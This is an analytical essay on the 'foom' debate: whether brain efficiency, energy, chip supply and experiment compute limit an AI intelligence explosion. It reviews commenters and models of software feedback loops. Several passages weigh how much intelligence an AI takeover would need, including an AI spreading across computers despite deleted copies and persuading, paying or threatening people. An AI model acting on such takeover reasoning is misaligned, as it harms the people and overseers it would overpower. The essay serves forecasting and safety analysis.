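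This depends heavily on the scaling law. Cannell thinks the brain is strong evidence for other ways of scaling, since a person learns from far less text than a language model does. If the larger network needed only the same amount of data, it would take only 10,000 times as much computation. Starting from 10²⁶ FLOP, the top of Cannell's range, the same chips could train it in about two years. That's feasible, but still too slow for a foom. A factory full of human-sized agents avoids the problem, because its owner pays for training once and can then copy the result.

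Cannell expects AI to become much smarter than people mainly by running faster on much more power. But he told habryka that he was attacking only Yudkowsky's foom story, and that buying more GPUs is far too slow to be part of it. That's a fair reply to Yudkowsky, but it means someone who expects a takeover by large numbers of agents can accept the whole thesis.

### How much intelligence a takeover needs

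Cannell's main answer is that energy tightly constrains superintelligence, though it is no great problem for early human-level AI. He reasons that an AI able to overpower humanity must, almost by definition, have more intelligence than all of humanity, and that intelligence takes computing power. At ten GPUs and 10 kilowatts per brain, matching 10 billion brains would take 100 billion GPUs and 100 terawatts. That is over 6,000 times the stock of chips at the end of 2025 and at least twenty times the world's power production.

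The brain efficiency thesis matters here because it limits how much more efficient chips can become. If they could become a million times more efficient, as Yudkowsky's figure suggests, the 100 terawatts would shrink to 100 megawatts, and one data center could match humanity. Cannell's thesis rules this out for conventional chips. But it allows them to come close to the brain's 10 watts, and 10 billion brains at 10 watts each need only 100 gigawatts, about 2% of 5 terawatts. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell expects future hardware to support up to a trillion brain-scale agents. So on his view, AI can eventually outnumber people a hundred to one, but not within days.

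Energy would also become a tighter limit if the stock of chips kept growing by a factor of 2.6 each year. At one kilowatt per H100 equivalent, the chips would need all 5 terawatts by about the end of 2031. The date would be later in practice because newer chips do more work per watt. Even so, the estimate supports Cannell's view that chips are the limit now and that energy would limit something much larger.

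habryka rejected the target of 10 billion and suggested that 10 million human equivalents, or fewer, might be enough. At one GPU each, that's fewer chips than were already running at the end of 2025. At ten GPUs each it takes 100 million, which the world would have by about the end of 2027 if the stock kept growing at the same rate. The two estimates of what a takeover requires differ by a factor of a thousand, and the efficiency of neurons has no bearing on which is closer.

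There are good reasons to think 10 billion is too high. Another commenter pointed out that most people are stacking shelves, driving or relaxing at any given moment, and that in many important jobs no number of average people can replace an expert. Kokotajlo compared SpaceX with an equally large group of ninth graders, who use as much energy but can't build rockets. DirectedEvolution, who questioned Cannell at length, worried that an AI might need little more than average intelligence if it was willing to do damage, if it could spread across many computers, and if it didn't care if people caught and deleted some of its copies.

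Byrnes went further and thought that 5,000 brains' worth of computing would be enough for a takeover, since Hitler and Stalin each took over a noticeable fraction of humanity with one brain. Both men had millions of people working for them, which weakens the comparison. But it does show that a takeover can use other people's brains, so an AI that could persuade, pay or threaten people wouldn't have to supply all the intelligence itself.

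Yonadav, a commenter on *Brain Efficiency*, had imagined a foom going far past the collective ability of civilization, so the idea that energy might stop it at around a billion human equivalents significantly changed his view. He also thought regulators might notice the jump in electricity use. Kokotajlo agreed that power companies could probably detect a large enough project, but said humanity would be "past the point of no return" long before AI reached a billion brains.

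Cannell also argues in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that a growing stock of chips helps the defenders too. Each year without a foom gives people more AI assistance, so a new AI has to overcome a more capable society. One commenter called this an assumption, because nothing guarantees that the ability needed to take over rises as fast as the ability of the average person with AI help. Another suspected that a world that depends on connected machines gives a hostile AI more to attack. Cannell's argument is strongest if many independent groups run AI systems that do what their owners want, but much weaker if most of the systems are copies of one model, because a flaw in that model would affect the defenders too.

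## Whether better software alone could cause an intelligence explosion

An AI that could get far more intelligence out of each chip would need neither better chips nor more of them. Yudkowsky's hard takeoff begins with an AI somewhat better than people at computer science improving its own algorithms on the hardware it already has. Nanotechnology comes late in his scenario. Cannell grants that software is the most uncertain part of his case. A reader can accept all his claims about synapses and still expect a hard takeoff, so he needs a separate argument that algorithms also have little room to improve.

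### Evolution, video games and AlphaZero

Cannell argues in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that evolution explored circuits for intelligence for hundreds of millions of years and kept finding similar ones in distant lineages. In his account, human researchers then repeated much of that search and also arrived at neural networks that learn to predict what they observe. Most of his detailed evidence, in *Brain Efficiency*, comes from vision. Artificial networks trained on natural images develop early layers much like the first visual area of the cortex. People can recognize a complex scene in between 100 milliseconds and a second, which leaves time for only a dozen to a hundred steps from one brain region to the next. He reasons that if two such different searches led to the same methods, a design many orders of magnitude (OOM) better must be very hard to find. He concedes that he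 has found "perhaps a few OOM improvement here or there", but thinks AI will need most of that just to become powerful at all.

Byrnes thought this was weak evidence, because both searches could have missed the same thing. He imagined a way of processing images that used fewer operations but needed 1,000 of them in sequence. At about 10 milliseconds a step, a brain would take ten seconds to process each image, so evolution would never have found it. AI researchers might not have found it either, since they borrowed neural networks from the brain. Cannell answered that researchers had tried many other approaches, and that serial computing doesn't scale. In one clock cycle, a chip with 100 billion transistors can do either one step of a serial program or tens of thousands of low-precision multiplications. Byrnes replied that an AI could have a large parallel processor with a small, fast serial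 one beside it. Cannell's argument works against a purely serial mind, which Byrnes wasn't proposing. But nobody in the exchange could name a serial algorithm that would give an AI this kind of advantage.

Cannell also argues from the history of video games. Each new generation of hardware made new algorithms possible, and programmers like John Carmack soon found out what it could do, but no programmer, however clever, will get a 2020s game engine to run on an Atari 2600. One commenter objected that game studios mostly try to save programmers' time, and guessed that with unlimited money they could at least halve the computing power that *The Witcher 3* needs. Halving it is only about a third of an order of magnitude, so the objection does little to weaken Cannell's argument.

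The record of AI research fits Cannell's argument less well. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) cites an OpenAI estimate that the computing needed to reach a fixed score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, halved every 16 months. At that rate, a hundredfold reduction takes about nine years. Researchers were clearly not exhausting the software improvements possible on each generation of chips within a year or two, although they also had bigger computers to experiment on each year.

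Yudkowsky's favorite example of fast software progress is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. Cannell replies that it trained on 5,000 of Google's AI chips and played far more games than any person could. He also argues that Go is simple enough that a small, fast network is ideal for it and most of a brain's capacity would go unused, while in the real world performance keeps improving as networks get larger.

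Cannell's own figures in *Brain Efficiency* complicate the point about practice. He estimated that AlphaZero matched human champions after about 40,000 games, roughly what a professional plays in ten years. Its advantage was that it examined at least ten times as many possible continuations per move as a person does. A program that learned as much from each step as a brain, and ran a million times faster, would have needed about five minutes, but AlphaZero took around 30 hours. AlphaZero is therefore good evidence that speed can make up for a learning algorithm worse than the brain's, but it gives little reason to think machines have a better one.

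Commenters doubted that simplicity explains the result. One said that AI had also beaten people at Dota 2, a much more complicated video game. Cannell replied that it is only slightly more complicated, since a single cheap processor core can simulate its whole world, and proposed driving as a better test. Another commenter said that simple rules don't make a problem easy to master, since even a superintelligence might never break some codes that have a short mathematical description.

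### Exceptional people and the comparison with apes

Albert Einstein did far more for physics than an average person could, with a brain of about the same size and power. A commenter asked why AI couldn't go further with whatever made Einstein's brain different. Cannell answered that fame exaggerates differences in ability, because the first person to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit. He also thinks human ability levels off at the top. About 100 billion people have lived, and he sees no sign that any of them was ten times as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann.

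Cannell had attributed the spread in intelligence mostly to harmful mutations, which would make the best minds nearly free of defects and therefore close to the limit. Another commenter replied that genetic studies had refuted this and that intelligence, like height, depends on many common gene variants. In that case, nobody has ever had all the favorable variants, and the best human minds needn't be near any limit. Cannell accepted that some programmers are ten times as productive as others, partly because they started young and concentrated for longer. A company that could copy its best AI researcher would gain at least that much over one with average staff. A gain of about one order of magnitude would be valuable but well short of an intelligence explosion.

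The comparison with apes is harder to answer. If efficient brains rule out a sudden jump by AI, they should also have ruled out humans leaving other animals behind. Cannell replies that language was a one-time transition, after which the amount of experience people could learn from grew with the population. In his view, a species either can pass on knowledge this way or can't, so AI has no further step of the same kind to take.

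Others argued that an AI could copy its whole mind, or perhaps merge with another, whereas people pass on only what they can put into words, and a great scientist's intuition is lost at death. An AI might also add capacity when it ran out, or reassign part of its visual system to mathematics. Cannell agreed that copying would preserve a lot of skill and intuition, but thought people had already recorded much of their most important knowledge. He expected a bigger brain to give diminishing returns, because it would still have only a lifetime of experience to learn from. His critic answered that a mind can generate unlimited experience by doing mathematics. AlphaZero is evidence for the critic's view, at least in fields where a program can check its own answers.

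Another commenter noted that growth accelerated with farming, long after people had fire and stone tools, and again with the Industrial Revolution, each time without a new kind of brain. Cannell counts these as improvements outside the brain. That makes them consistent with his claim about brains, but it also means very large gains can come from better methods and organization, which AI systems could develop too.

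Several people in the 2023 discussion took intermediate positions. The commenter who expected two orders of magnitude (OOM) of improvement, plus or minus one, in six to twelve months thought each new generation of AI would be less than twice as good as the last, and that the first few would take a few months each. Reaching two OOM would take at least seven generations, so the later ones would have to come faster to fit that timeline. After one to three OOM, progress would have to wait for new hardware.

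### Byrnes's opposite conclusion from the brain

The brain's efficiency can also be a reason to expect a faster takeoff. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes treats the human cortex as proof that a learning algorithm far better than today's exists. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, and the instructions for building it fit into a small genome, so he expects the algorithm to be fairly simple. Nobody knows how it works yet, but he thinks that once somebody does, AI could reach human level on something like one gaming GPU, with a thousandth of the training compute that language models used in 2022.

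This estimate is much lower than Cannell's. Even if a 2022 model used the 10²⁵ FLOP that Cannell guessed for GPT-4, which is a generous assumption, a thousandth of that is 10²² FLOP, or a hundredth of the bottom of Cannell's range for human-level AI.

Byrnes expects zero to thirty person-years of research between the first impressive results from the new method and superintelligence, over at most about two calendar years. He thinks this takeoff wouldn't require AI to improve itself. In his view, most of the difficulty comes before the method does anything impressive, since it can't reach human level quickly by imitating human text. A method that can get that far by itself should be able to keep improving, as AlphaZero did. He lists more neurons, more speed, better motivation and copying as easy ways to improve on a human brain.

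Cannell and Byrnes agree about more than their conclusions suggest. In 2022 Cannell thought that only missing knowledge about the brain kept people from building human-level AI on existing chips. If someone found that knowledge suddenly, AI could jump to human level even if the brain were perfectly efficient. Cannell's thesis covers only what happens after AI reaches human level, and it allows many of the improvements Byrnes describes because they use more hardware or power.

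The usual objection to Byrnes is that somebody would already have found such a valuable algorithm. He concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare, but mentions wheels on suitcases as an obvious idea that took a long time. He also compares the search to the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved when he wrote and which people have since proved with AI. That proof makes it less plausible that language models will stay in the same category as search engines and programming tools, as he predicts. If language models can do original research, they may find the new algorithm first, and the world would be better prepared for it than he expects.

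### A model of the feedback loop

Since 2025, researchers at Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, have quantified the idea that better software alone could cause an intelligence explosion. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) point out that an explosion might require only better programs for existing chips, whereas sceptics tend to concentrate on how fast AI could build better chips. Davidson and Houlden then modelled how large and how fast such an explosion would be.

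The model starts when AI can do all the work of human AI researchers, and the supply of chips is fixed. Better software makes these AIs more productive, and they produce still better software. A doubling of software is any improvement worth as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips.

Better software means more research, but each further improvement is harder to find, and the balance between these effects determines whether the loop speeds up. Davidson and Houlden combine them into r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, so doublings get faster if r is above 1 and slower if r is below 1. The exponent p is below 1 because extra researchers get in each other's way and because labor is only part of what research needs.

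With p set to 1, the multiplier is 2^(1/r − 1). At r = 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, and at r = 0.7, each takes about 35% longer. Davidson and Houlden's middle assumptions imply a p of about 0.3, which makes doubling times change much more gradually. The table gives the time to improve software by two orders of magnitude when the first doubling takes three months, ignoring any upper limit.

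| r | Time for 2 OOM if p = 1 | Time for 2 OOM if p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 54 months | 26 months |
| 1 | 20 months | 20 months |
| 2 | 9 months | 15 months |

They estimate that the recent doubling time, with human researchers in charge, is three months. They assume that AI would replace each researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Because experiments would still take computing time, this 900-fold increase in labor would speed up software progress by only 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. At the median, the first doubling would take about 11 days.

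To estimate r, they began with Epoch AI's figure of 1.4 for computer vision and adjusted it several times:

- Better training also makes models more capable, which raises r to 2.8.
- Improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, raise it to 4.
- A fixed supply of chips for experiments lowers it to 3.
- Researchers would no longer get ever larger computers on which to find new algorithms, which lowers it to 1.7.
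- Ideas will have become harder to find by about 2030, which lowers it to 1.2.

The adjustments are rough, and some are larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that progress speeds up at first. They also estimate about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. These are years of overall progress at recent rates, including progress from chips, and each equals about one order of magnitude of effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency).

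Half of recent progress came from software, so if software improved eight times faster while chips stayed fixed, overall progress would be four times as fast. Two orders of magnitude of progress would then take about six months, close to what the 2023 commenter expected. That is far slower than a takeoff within days, but it is also far from a ceiling on progress. Davidson and Houlden give about a 10% chance to ten years of progress, or roughly ten orders of magnitude, within four months. Cannell would regard that as very unlikely, and it would meet his definition of foom except that it takes months.

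### Where the gains would stop

Software progress can't continue forever, and the brain efficiency thesis matters most for estimating where it stops. Davidson and Houlden use human learning as a yardstick, assuming that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP and that training the first AI able to replace researchers takes 10²⁸ FLOP. Training would then have to become about four orders of magnitude more efficient to match a person, though they allow for two to six. They add further gains beyond human learning, which they admit involve a lot of guesswork, for a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

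The less efficiently the first human-level AI learns, the more room there is for better software to cause an intelligence explosion afterwards. If training that AI takes only the 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP that Cannell expects, its learning efficiency will already be within about two orders of magnitude of the brain's, and software will have little left to gain if the brain is itself efficient. If training takes 10²⁸ FLOP, the brain is evidence that an improvement of at least four orders of magnitude is possible.

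Several of the gains beyond human learning are compatible with Cannell's thesis, because he claims that the brain is efficient for a fixed amount of experience, and an AI developer can change both the amount and the quality. Davidson and Houlden think the brain gets too little experience for its size, with about 10¹⁴ synapses but only a billion or so moments to learn from. By the scaling laws for language models, a smaller network with more data could match the brain using perhaps four or five orders of magnitude less computing, although the brain may follow different laws. An expert also spends only a small part of life studying the relevant subject, so concentrated study could save another factor of three to ten.

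A closer limit would also slow progress earlier. In the model, r falls steadily and reaches zero at the limit. If it starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way there, and progress begins to slow. That happens after a nearly fiftyfold improvement in efficiency if the limit is ten OOM away, but after less than a fivefold improvement if it is four OOM away. So even if Cannell were wrong about synapses, he could still have a good argument against a long explosion if he were right about the brain's learning algorithm.

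### Whether experiments need more chips

An AI company with a million tireless researchers would still have to test their ideas on a limited number of chips. Davidson and Houlden assume that extra labor can partly make up for this, however scarce chips become relative to researchers. AI researchers have given their opinions in interviews, though about conditions that nobody has experienced. Five interviewed for an earlier study expected a 900-fold increase in labor to speed up overall progress by between 2 and 20 times. In interviews for *AI 2027*, a forecast of a rapid takeoff, researchers guessed that a tenfold cut in computing would slow their work by only 40%.

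In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied this question using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model implied that companies can substitute labor for computing power. When they accounted for the need for experiments to grow along with the largest models, they found instead that labor and computing power are of little use without each other. In that case, the feedback loop would soon stall if the number of chips stayed fixed. The data fit both models, so the question is still open.

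Past progress in algorithms may also have depended on growth in computing power. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tested some innovations at small scale and used published results for others, but together these accounted for less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from the switch to transformers, the type of network behind current language models, whose advantage over the older type grows with the amount of computing power used. With a fixed stock of chips, that kind of advantage would stop growing. This is a good reason to doubt estimates of r that simply extend the past trend, and Davidson and Houlden's reduction from 3 to 1.7 may be too small.

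More recent evidence favors faster progress. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task. AI models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025. A company that gets the same findings from less than half the computing has, in effect, more than doubled its chips for experiments. But each new model has also benefited from a growing supply of chips, so the trend might not continue if that supply stopped growing.

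Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms can reduce the computing needed for experiments and training runs. This weakens Cannell's calculation of how long the world's GPUs would need for each new level of intelligence. He assumed that every level takes ten times as much computing as the last, but if software becomes ten times more efficient in the meantime, the next training run takes no longer than the previous one. A company could also use some of the improvement to shorten its runs. Davidson and Houlden tried a version of their model in which AI developers retrain from scratch and shorten their runs in this way. They still reached their main conclusion that progress averaged over a year could easily be three times faster than now, and possibly ten, but not thirty without a radically new method.
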